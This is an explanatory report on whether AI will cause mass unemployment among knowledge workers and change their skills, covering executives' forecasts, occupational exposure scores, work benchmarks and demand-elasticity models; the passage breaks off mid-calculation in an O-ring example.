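# Will AI cause mass unemployment among knowledge workers, and will it raise or strip their skills?

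## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

Technological unemployment occurs when machines take over work faster than people find other work. For most of its history, the worry was about manual labour, such as weaving and farm work. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it has shifted to office work. The large language models behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots handle text, figures and computer code, and newer ones act as agents, which carry out long series of steps with little supervision. Economists, AI companies and politicians disagree about whether this will cause mass unemployment among desk workers, and whether working with AI will make those who keep their jobs more or less skilled.

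### The forecasts

The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2025, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

Those are two claims, and the second is much stronger than the first. US unemployment stood near 4 percent at the time. Even if half of all entry-level desk jobs vanished and none of the people affected found other work, unemployment would reach 10 percent only if those jobs made up about 12 percent of the labour force, which is conceivable. Reaching 20 percent would require a share of about 32 percent, which is hard to believe. The upper end of the forecast therefore requires job losses well beyond the entry level, or a general slump as well.

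Amodei has restated the forecast several times since, not always in the same direction. He repeated it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported it as a prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be eliminated within one to five years. But in the passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote "disrupted", which is weaker because a job can change completely without being eliminated. The end of the one-to-five-year window also moved, from May 2030 in the May 2025 forecast to January 2031 in the January 2026 one.

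Amodei gave a much gentler version on 5 May 2026, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He appealed to the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines raised total coal consumption, because people found more uses for cheaper power. But a tenfold rise in output per person keeps everyone in work only if customers buy ten times as much, and Jevons showed only that such growth in demand is possible. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that an economy under unusual strain might suffer a "big disruption".

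In June, Amodei returned to his earlier warning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a decent possibility of "significant enduring job loss" whatever companies do to avoid it, and suggested that this may be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. Lichtenberg had suggested that Amodei softened his position in May either because of new evidence or because frightening people was politically damaging. Neither explanation easily accounts for his return to the warning a month later. It seems more likely that Amodei thinks a wide range of outcomes is possible and emphasizes different ends of that range at different times.

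Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in January 2025, in remarks quoted by Axios, that "probably in 2025" his company and others would have an AI able to work as a mid-level software engineer. His forecast was about what AI can do, not how many people have jobs, and the two can diverge for years. One of Amodei's forecasts illustrates the gap. Kahn recalls that early in 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. By January 2026 that was largely true inside Anthropic, but at most other businesses AI was writing between 20 and 40 percent of the code.

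The most precise denial comes from Peter McCrory, head of economics at the same company, Anthropic, who wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, contrasted that statement with Amodei's warnings. The dates allow both forecasts to be right, since McCrory's ends in July 2027 and Amodei's runs to 2030 or beyond, but McCrory also doubts the scale Amodei warns of. The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, went further in the same month and denied that any milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He set no deadline, and he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

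A forecast from someone who sells the product deserves some suspicion, though that doesn't make it false. The claim that an AI can replace half of a profession's recruits is also an advertisement for the AI, and Kahn calls the January essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy. Anthropic has since published scenarios for the US job market, and Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reported that they included three levels of disruption.

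### Tasks, jobs and unemployment

A good part of the quarrel comes from people using "job loss" for several different things.

A knowledge worker is someone who mainly handles information at a desk. The term covers clerks and call-centre agents as well as programmers and lawyers, and "white-collar worker" means much the same. A task is one activity within a job, such as drafting a contract. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that usually go together. The economist Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and so has more time to understand what the client wants and to test a strategy. In this example, the lawyer keeps the job after losing one task, and the service improves.

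Automation means AI does a task in place of a person. Complementary use, which some writers call augmentation, means AI helps a person who still does the task. The same program can serve either purpose. A translator who asks a chatbot for three renderings of an awkward sentence is using it as a complement, while a publisher who sends it the whole manuscript has automated the translation. Anthropic's research in 2025 found that people used its models mainly as a complement, according to Axios. Amodei based his warning on the expectation that companies would shift towards automation within a couple of years or less.

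Displacement is the loss of work in a particular job or occupation because a machine does it. Unemployment is narrower, because US statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. Large-scale displacement can therefore have little effect on the unemployment rate, in at least three ways.

A call-centre agent replaced by a chatbot may be selling phones in a shop a month later, perhaps for less money. Employment statistics will count that person as employed both before and after the change.

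A company can also leave a post empty without anyone losing a job. Axios reported that business leaders were pausing new job listings until they knew whether AI could do the work. It disclosed that its own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could fill it. The graduate who would have filled the post may take different work or stay on at university, and no statistic links that choice to AI.

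The last way is to leave the labour force. A 62-year-old bookkeeper whose clients switch to software may look for work for a few months, then give up and retire early. Once the search stops, the official unemployment count no longer includes them.

A rise in unemployment of five percentage points within a few years, with AI as the main cause, would be mass unemployment by any ordinary use of the words. For comparison, the recession of 2007 to 2009 raised US unemployment from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009. The number of people looking for work grew from under 8 million to over 15 million, and the unemployment rate took about six years to fall back. If desk workers make up half the labour force and all the losses from AI fall on them, their own unemployment rate would have to rise by ten points to raise the national rate by five.

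Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework published in June 2026 under the same title as Amodei's essay, uses similar levels. It has one set of measures for unemployment of roughly 5 percent, another for 10 percent and a third for unprecedented rates. Anthropic also advises governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment and wages, since people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. This is sensible, but falling pay is a separate harm from unemployment, and evidence of one does not establish the other.

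### The argument for mass unemployment

Few of the people who make these forecasts set out the reasoning step by step. Put in order, it needs four premises.

The first premise is that desk work is more exposed to AI than any other kind of work, meaning that AI could do or greatly speed up a larger share of its tasks.

Premise 2: Exposed tasks become lost jobs, because employers use AI to do the same work with fewer people.

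Premise 3: No human part of the work remains that is valuable enough to keep up the demand for people to do it.

Premise 4: The people displaced are not absorbed elsewhere, either in other desk jobs or in work of another kind.

Conclusion: Large numbers of knowledge workers become unemployed and stay so for a long time.

The conclusion depends on all four claims, so a critic needs to refute only one. Amodei's remark about the last 10 percent of the job, if correct, refutes the claim that no valuable human part remains. At the same event, Dimon accepted that a town can lose its factory but said that capitalist society is very good at recreating jobs, so he rejects the claim that displaced people won't find other work. Amodei also pointed out that companies can choose between doing the same with less and doing more with what they have. A company that chooses to do more has tasks exposed to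 AI but doesn't cut jobs.

The fourth premise has the most historical evidence against it. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" for job losses that occur when ways of saving labour are found faster than new uses for it. He thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Most economists came to doubt that machines cause lasting unemployment, reasoning that cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, which creates work supplying them. David Ricardo had argued in 1821 that machinery could do workers lasting harm, but by the 1870s rising prosperity had made that view unfashionable in Britain. The fear returned in the United States in the 1930s and again in the 1960s, and major federal studies towards the end of both episodes found no long-term technological unemployment. However, on both occasions war reduced unemployment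 before anyone had settled the theoretical argument.

Amodei knows this history but doesn't expect it to repeat. The January essay gives four reasons, which thezvi lists. First, the change is faster, so people and institutions have less time to adjust. Second, AI affects a wider range of work. A farmhand replaced by a tractor could go to a factory, and a factory hand could later go to an office, but a technology that covers most kinds of thinking also covers most of the desk jobs a displaced desk worker would naturally move to. Third, AI is matching lower levels of cognitive ability before higher ones, so it may shut out people of lower ability across many occupations at once, whereas earlier machines affected particular trades. Fourth, developers quickly fix each model's weaknesses, whereas in the past such gaps left people with work to do alongside the machine.

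He also responds to the usual objections. He grants that companies adopt technology slowly, which is why his window runs to five years, although he suspects that AI able to do most or all jobs will exist well before then. He is unsure how well physical work will protect people from losing jobs to AI. He is even less certain about work that benefits from a human touch, though he doubts there is enough of it.

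The oldest objection is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise where its relative advantage lies. On this view, people would always have something worth selling. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even tiny costs of dealing with the person could cancel the gain, and that wages could be very low in any case. His first point supports the claim that displaced people would not find other work. Very low wages would be a serious problem, but people earning them would still be employed.

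### Skill

The other dispute is about the work that remains. One side expects AI to take over the drudgery and leave people with the harder, more interesting work, so that skill rises. The other expects AI to take over the work that needed expertise, leaving people to supply its inputs and check its output. Both sides tend to switch between two meanings of "skill".

Skill can mean what a job requires. Suppose an insurance claims handler once had to know hundreds of policy rules and now reads the relevant one off a screen. The employer can now fill the post with someone who has had a week's training. The job has been deskilled, even if no claims handler has lost an ability. A job is upskilled when it comes to demand more expertise.

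In the other meaning, skill is what a person can do. That ability may fade, or never form, because a machine does the work that would have given the person practice. In a newspaper article that Axios quoted, Aneesh Raman, chief economic opportunity officer at LinkedIn, gave the example of first-year lawyers "who once cut their teeth on document review". If AI does the review, a senior lawyer's job may demand as much judgement as ever, or more, while fewer young lawyers get the practice that used to develop it. A person's ability can also rise if the AI explains its work and the person learns from it.

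Neither meaning implies a particular change in the number of jobs. An occupation that becomes easier to enter may employ more people at lower pay, while employers may keep a few experts and dismiss the rest in one that becomes harder to enter.

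## Why desk work is more exposed to AI than physical work

The argument for mass unemployment starts from the premise that desk work is more exposed to AI than any other kind of work. Twenty years ago few economists would have accepted this, because most expected computers to keep replacing clerks and assembly workers while making lawyers, doctors and analysts more productive.

### The old limit on computers

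In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane explained which tasks computers had taken over and why. A programmer had to write out every step of a task before a computer could do it. The economists called tasks that could be written out this way routine. Calculation, record-keeping and repetitive assembly were routine. Legal writing and medical diagnosis were not, and the economists expected computers to assist the professionals who did them. Truck driving and cleaning were not routine either, but they thought computers could do little to replace or help those workers.

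The dividing line between exposed and safe jobs was therefore different from today's. Bookkeepers and assembly workers were both exposed, while lawyers and cleaners were both fairly safe.

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. People recognise a friend's face without being able to list the features they go by, a good editor can feel that a paragraph drags before finding the reason, and a cleaner knows how firmly to hold a wet glass. A programmer can't write down a rule that nobody can state, so for decades tacit knowledge protected both the editor and the cleaner from automation.

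Machine learning gets around the problem because nobody has to state the rule. Developers give a program examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits them. They first train a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. That text reflects editors' judgement about when a paragraph drags, because editors chose what to let through, even though none of them could have turned that judgement into a rule.

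In principle, a program could learn to grip the wet glass the same way, from enough recordings of hands washing up. So tacit knowledge explains why computers were stuck for so long, but not why they then advanced so much faster at legal writing than at cleaning.

### Why physical work is harder to automate

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, yet nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and keeping their balance for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are highly refined and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard mainly because they aren't very good at it.

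The observation has held up better than the evolutionary explanation for it. Sight is as old as movement, yet machine learning made computers good at recognising photographs in the 2010s, years before any program could write a decent essay. So the evolutionary age of an ability is a poor guide to how soon AI will have it. The internet is full of both photographs and essays, which suggests some more practical reasons why desk work is more exposed.

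One reason is that AI has far more text to learn from than recordings of physical movement. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings that many laboratories pooled in 2023, held roughly a million movements. Tokens and movements aren't comparable units, but the gap is plainly vast. People publish what they write, but until recently hardly anyone recorded physical details such as how hard their fingers pressed.

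Trial and error is also much faster and easier on a computer. A program learning to write code can make thousands of attempts and test each one within seconds. A robot learning to fold shirts has to physically fold one on every attempt, and someone has to unfold it before the next. Simulation helps, but soft cloth and slippery surfaces are difficult to simulate well.

Automating physical work also takes more hardware. When a company releases a better language model, every customer can use it the same day on the laptop they already own. A better robot has to be built in a factory, and then it needs space, charging and repairs.

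Mistakes in desk work are also usually easier to catch before they do harm. A lawyer can discard a bad AI draft before it reaches the court, but a robot can drop a patient before anyone has time to step in. This advantage shrinks as companies let AI agents make payments or change records without a person checking first.

Nothing in this list is permanent. Companies can buy robot data, for instance by paying people to steer robots by hand for months, and hardware gets cheaper once factories make it in quantity. The gap in exposure between desk work and physical work may therefore narrow, so Amodei's doubts about how well physical jobs will shelter people are reasonable.

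### How researchers score exposure

Most research on this subject relies on a single set of scores, which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced for the United States. The project came largely from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Human raters, and separately the model GPT-4, then put each task into one of three classes:

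- E0, no exposure: a language model would not cut the time for the task by half without making the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone would at least halve the time, at equal quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but developers could build software on top of one that would.

"Equal quality" means that the recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped with the work. Translating a text is E1. Negotiating a contract is E2, since both sides would first have to agree to use a new tool. Repairing faulty equipment is E0, because the model cannot do physical work.

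The main score, called beta, counts E2 tasks at half weight because the extra software takes further investment:

beta = share of tasks in E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks in E2

In one desk job, interpreting and translating, the human raters put 76.5 percent of tasks in E1. The occupation's beta is 82.4 percent, which implies that another 11.8 percent of tasks are in E2 (76.5 + 0.5 × 11.8 = 82.4) and about 11.7 percent are unexposed. The raters put none of dishwashers' tasks in E1 or E2, so the beta for dishwashers is 0. Dishwashers are one of 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, along with motorcycle mechanics, stonemasons and short-order cooks. Trades that people enter through an apprenticeship have a few exposed tasks. On average, about 1 percent are in E1 and 6 percent in E2, which makes a beta of 4 percent.

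Interpreters have a beta of 82.4 percent, but they would save about 38 percent of the working day if all their tasks took equally long and a chatbot halved the time for each E1 task. Beta is therefore not the share of a job that AI can do. The saving could be larger, because Eloundou and her co-authors found in their own trial ratings that the software could do the core of the work or nearly all of it for most tasks that passed the threshold.

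Exposure generally rises with training and pay. Mean beta is 6 percent in occupations that need at most three months' preparation and 47 percent in those that need two to four years, such as graphic design. The mean falls to 43 percent in occupations with the longest preparation, such as law and pharmacy. Jobs that typically require a bachelor's degree average 47 percent, compared with 10 percent for jobs that require no formal qualification. The occupations most exposed to language models also tend to score lowest on older measures of exposure to robots.

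The raters had to imagine a model that reads and writes text, and they had to mark tasks needing a lot of human contact as unexposed, so manual work was very unlikely to score high. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that this score and another leading one largely relabel how cognitive a job is. If so, the finding that cognitive jobs are the most exposed is close to circular. The scores are evidence about language models, and they can't show that physical work is safe from AI in general.

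They are also old. The raters imagined a model that could take in only about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year. Repeating the exercise with a newer model does not solve the problem, because the scores depend heavily on which model is used. Yin, Vu and Persico, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three recent models, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reported that GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent.

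This is a problem for anyone who needs a particular occupation's exact score, but it does less to weaken the broad contrast between desk and physical work. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Exposure Scores* that the ratings are stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work. The models' ratings differ most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical tasks. One can be fairly confident that a translator is more exposed than a stonemason, but much less confident about where a site manager falls between them.

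### What people use AI for at work

Another approach is to look at what people do with AI. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a measure of observed exposure for Anthropic, based on records of Claude use. They count a task only if Eloundou and her colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use. They give automation full weight and complementary use half. They then average across all the tasks in an occupation, weighted by the time each task takes.

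Suppose a claims clerk spends 40 percent of the week on tasks that Claude's users have automated, 30 percent on tasks they use it to help with, and 30 percent on tasks nobody uses it for. The clerk's observed exposure is 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 percent.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers, who type information from documents into databases, are at 67 percent, and financial analysts also rank high. Thirty percent of American workers have an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics.

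Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no exposure, using survey data from just before ChatGPT came out. The exposed group earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. The exposed workers were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women. Programmers head the list of exposed jobs and are mostly men, but clerical and customer service workers, who are mostly women, far outnumber them.

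Observed exposure is also biased, because it covers only one company's customers. Programmers use Claude heavily, which may explain some of their lead over other occupations. For every 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less job growth between 2024 and 2034, whereas the Eloundou scores alone show no such link. This link gives the measure only weak support, because the projections may be wrong. Massenkoff and McCrory also used their measure to look for higher unemployment among exposed workers, and found no clear rise.

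AI use lags far behind what is feasible. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude's recorded use covered only 33 percent.

### How well AI does the work

Exposure scores are based on judgements of what AI could do, and usage records show what people try to do with it. Neither measures how well AI does the work, so researchers also have to give it real work and have professionals grade the results.

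For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 mostly digital occupations and had them write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, with reference files. A task took a professional seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. In 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* later reported 84.9 percent for GPT‑5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

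Later results are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates models against each other using Elo scores, as in chess, and includes no human professionals for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, against 1600 for the DeepSeek model that anchors the scale. On the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about 82 percent of the time, which shows that models have continued to improve.

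The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different impression. It tests AI agents on 240 complete projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, Scale AI reports. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

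GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 percent of the GDPval tasks and 6.3 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects. Both percentages count work at least as good as a professional's, so most of the gap must come from the tasks and how the judges graded them. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets or slides, and the instructions contain everything the model needs. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require an agent to use design software and produce something that looks right. One required a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and misshapen.

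Moravec's imbalance also seems to exist within desk work. An architect and an accountant both work at a computer, but the architect's work depends far more on sight and a sense of space. The Center for AI Safety found that the models it tested were no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer, and that they still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

These weak spots are unlikely to last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that the model scored 95.9 percent on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, one of OpenAI's published measures of professional work, the score rose from 18.1 to 41.4 percent. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers to study AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based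 job tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across all the tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on particular kinds of task. If that continues, a desk job is unlikely to stay safe just because AI does it badly this year.

A high score on either test doesn't show that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and largely self-contained. Patwardhan and her co-authors excluded work that requires talking to other people or knowing a lot that isn't in the files, and their models did worse when given less context. In an office, working out what needs to be done can be a large part of the work.

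### Physical jobs that test the contrast

Driverless taxis are the best counterexample. Driving was a standard example of a task that computers could not take over, but Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. This does not affect a taxi driver's Eloundou score, because the raters considered only language models and the software built around them. A job can therefore have a low exposure score even when a machine does its central task.

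Driving also shows how long physical work can take to automate. A robot car from Stanford won a race across the Mojave Desert in 2005, but Waymo didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Driving is also relatively easy to automate, because roads are built to common standards, cars can record millions of miles of data, and a car mostly has to avoid touching things.

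In warehouses, too, robots handle some tasks more easily than others. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but many of these machines mainly carry shelves or carts across a flat floor that Amazon laid out for them. An employer can redesign a warehouse to suit robots, but not a customer's kitchen. Picking one soft or oddly shaped item out of a crowded bin is much harder for a robot, and Amazon still employed over a million people.

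Surgeons are highly educated, but much of their skill is manual. The robots already common in operating theatres are mostly instruments that a surgeon controls from a console, though more autonomous ones are coming. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery, a key stage of gallbladder removal, on eight sets of organs from dead pigs without a person steering it. Operating on a living patient, who bleeds and breathes, is harder, so robots are still a long way from replacing surgeons.

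Nursing combines physical work and desk work. One O\*NET task for acute care nurses is setting up and monitoring ventilators and catheters, which someone has to do by hand at the bedside. Writing up notes is ordinary desk work. Eloundou and her colleagues found hospitals to be among the more exposed industries, which makes sense given their records and billing. AI could take over much of a nurse's paperwork, and the hospital could still need almost as many nurses at the bedside.

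A general-purpose robot would do more than any of these machines to close the gap, because it could move between physical jobs as a language model moves between desk tasks. Such robots have started doing paid work. In November 2025 the American company Figure said that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about eleven months, though this was one repetitive task in one place. A month earlier, 1X had begun taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, planning for a remote human operator to steer it through chores it hadn't learned. Robots have no doubt improved since then, but both cases suggest that the difficulty is handling variety, such as a new kitchen or an unfamiliar object.

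With today's technology, desk work is therefore generally more exposed to AI than physical work. AI does best where examples are plentiful, surroundings are predictable and mistakes are easy to catch. Most desk work fits that description and most physical work doesn't, though motorway driving fits it better than some office work does.

### What exposure scores leave out

A list of tasks doesn't show which ones matter most. Eloundou and her co-authors admit that barbers score reasonably high on exposure because their scoring doesn't account for how important each task is to the occupation. Software can speed up a barber's bookings and bookkeeping, but the main task is cutting hair. Using O\*NET's importance ratings made little difference to their overall results, though it could matter a good deal for a particular job.

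The scores also leave out adoption. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites survey estimates that employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. Some of the gap between exposure and use may close as people learn to use the tools, but some may remain because workers and employers have preferences about what to automate. Lund and colleagues describe an audit of 844 tasks in which workers identified a set they did not want automated, whether or not AI could do them.

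Cost is missing as well. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project. The median project was worth $200, but at a success rate of 15.8 percent, a client who spent the full $150 on every attempt would pay about $950 for each acceptable result. The true figure is lower because most attempts stayed under the limit and AI prices tend to fall. But the client would also have to pay someone to pick out the acceptable results.

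The law can also limit the use of AI. Eloundou and her co-authors rate authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, yet Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it, and it gives legal limits as one explanation for such gaps. Similarly, however good a language model's arguments are, courts generally require a licensed lawyer to present them on a client's behalf.

The scores don't account for demand either. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* calls exposure alone "too blunt" to identify where AI may affect jobs first, so it also considers whether the work needs a human and how much more of it customers would buy at a lower price. An interpreter's beta is 82.4 percent whether cheaper translation triples the amount people buy or leaves it unchanged.

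## When exposed tasks become lost jobs

The second premise of the argument for mass unemployment is that employers use AI to do the same work with fewer people. If AI cuts the human labour on each page by 30 percent, a translation agency with 100 translators would need only 70 to produce the same number of pages. But if lower prices led customers to order twice as many pages, it would need 140.

Exposure scores can't tell these two outcomes apart, but people often read them as forecasts anyway. Early in 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a ranking of occupations that he had put together over a weekend, and it spread on social media as a list of doomed jobs. Karpathy then explained that a language model had merely estimated how digital each job was, according to the blogger aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

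### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists usually start from a framework that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in 2019, in which production is a collection of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Gans explains that when a machine takes over a task, three forces affect the demand for labour.

Displacement is the direct loss of work to machines. The productivity effect adds work: when a machine makes a product cheaper, customers buy more of it, which creates more work in the tasks people still do. New tasks also add work if people are better at them than machines are, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

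Mediocre AI can be worse for employment than excellent AI that takes over the same tasks. Both displace workers, but the productivity effect is only as large as the saving. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) call automation "first-order bad, second-order okay" in the standard models. A chatbot that handles complaints only slightly more cheaply than a call-centre agent removes the agent's work while barely lowering any price. A much better chatbot removes the same work but leaves customers with more money to spend, which supports jobs elsewhere.

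New tasks have created many jobs in the past. Autor and several colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks may not appear as fast as old ones disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the three decades before their paper, automation in the United States had displaced workers faster, while the creation of new tasks for them had weakened. Exposure scores cover only tasks that people already do, so they can't be used to predict how many new ones will appear.

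### How much more customers would buy

The size of the productivity effect depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the translation agency passes its whole saving on to customers, so that price and labour per page both fall to 0.7 of their old level. With an elasticity of ε, customers buy 0.7^(−ε) times as many pages. Each page takes 0.7 times as much labour, so employment changes to

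0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 0.7^(1 − ε)

times its old level. The table gives the result for this saving and for the 90 percent saving in Amodei's example.

| Elasticity of demand | Employment if labour per unit falls 30% | Employment if labour per unit falls 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | down 16% | down 68% |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 20% | up 216% |

A 30 percent cut in labour per unit means that each worker produces 43 percent more, a larger gain than most workplace experiments have found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual gain at 15 to 30 percent on the tasks studied, though many of those experiments used older models.

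The formula probably understates job losses, because prices rarely fall as much as labour costs do. If translators' pay makes up 60 percent of the cost of a page, a 30 percent saving on labour lowers the price by at most 18 percent. Keeping all the translators employed would then require an elasticity of about 1.8 instead of 1. It would have to be higher still if the agency kept part of the saving as profit or paid a lot for the AI.

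The formula also assumes that people keep their share of the work on every additional page. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption in a simulated labour market where firms can fill posts with people or with AI. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although the formula predicts more jobs. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by less than one point. We can't learn the real threshold from a simulation, but the mechanism is plausible, because growing demand creates fewer jobs for people if AI can do the additional work too. Even in the low-elasticity case, about 60 percent of the lost jobs came from firms hiring fewer people, and the rest from layoffs.

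Elasticity can also change as a product gets cheaper. The economist James Bessen found that nineteenth-century machines eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, because most people owned few clothes and bought more as prices fell. Once they had plenty, further labour savings reduced the number of weavers. An occupation can therefore grow for years under automation and then shrink, with no change in the technology.

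### What is known about desk services

Good estimates of these elasticities are scarce, even for large professions. Maheshri and Winston (2014), in *An exploratory study of the pricing of legal services*, remarked that little was known about what influences lawyers' prices, though Americans were spending some $200 billion a year on legal services. Schroeter, Smith and Cox (1987), in *Advertising and Competition in Routine Legal Service Markets*, used fees in 17 metropolitan areas to estimate elasticities for three routine services, but only for individual firms. Employment in law depends instead on the elasticity of demand for the whole profession. Demand for a single firm is normally much more elastic, because a client who switches to a cheaper lawyer raises that lawyer's sales without adding to the profession's total.

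The case for optimism about legal jobs is that many people who need a lawyer don't have one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, argues that cheaper legal work will bring in more clients and create new kinds of legal labour. AI can also add work in disputes, because if one side uses it to file twice as many motions, the other side has to answer them.

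But people who need legal help won't necessarily hire lawyers. A tenant facing eviction may be unable to pay even a tenth of today's fee, or may ask a chatbot instead. A company that already has all its contracts reviewed won't sign twice as many just because review is cheaper. Fortune (2026) raises this doubt about legal memos and consulting slides, and adds that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while accounting as a whole grew. Chang makes a reasonable argument that demand will grow, but doesn't estimate whether it will grow enough.

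The closest available estimate for software comes from Anthropic (2025), which studied how businesses use its models through their own programs. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1 percent more had 0.29 percent less use. That would be a low elasticity, but it measures demand for AI. Demand for finished software could be far more elastic, since AI is only one of the things a company pays for when it has a program built.

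### When freed time makes the rest of the job better

An average exposure score counts each of a job's tasks separately, but in many jobs the value of one task depends on how well another is done. A well-argued brief is worthless if the lawyer files it in the wrong court, and a correct financial model does little good if nobody understands the presentation.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this dependence in *O-Ring Automation*. The name comes from the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the accident to describe production in which one weak part can ruin the whole. Such a model multiplies the qualities of the tasks, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero.

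Suppose a job has two tasks and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. A worker who splits the day evenly produces

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Now the firm buys a machine that does one task at a quality of 0.4. This is worse than the worker managed, but the worker can spend the whole day on the other task, which reaches a quality of 1:

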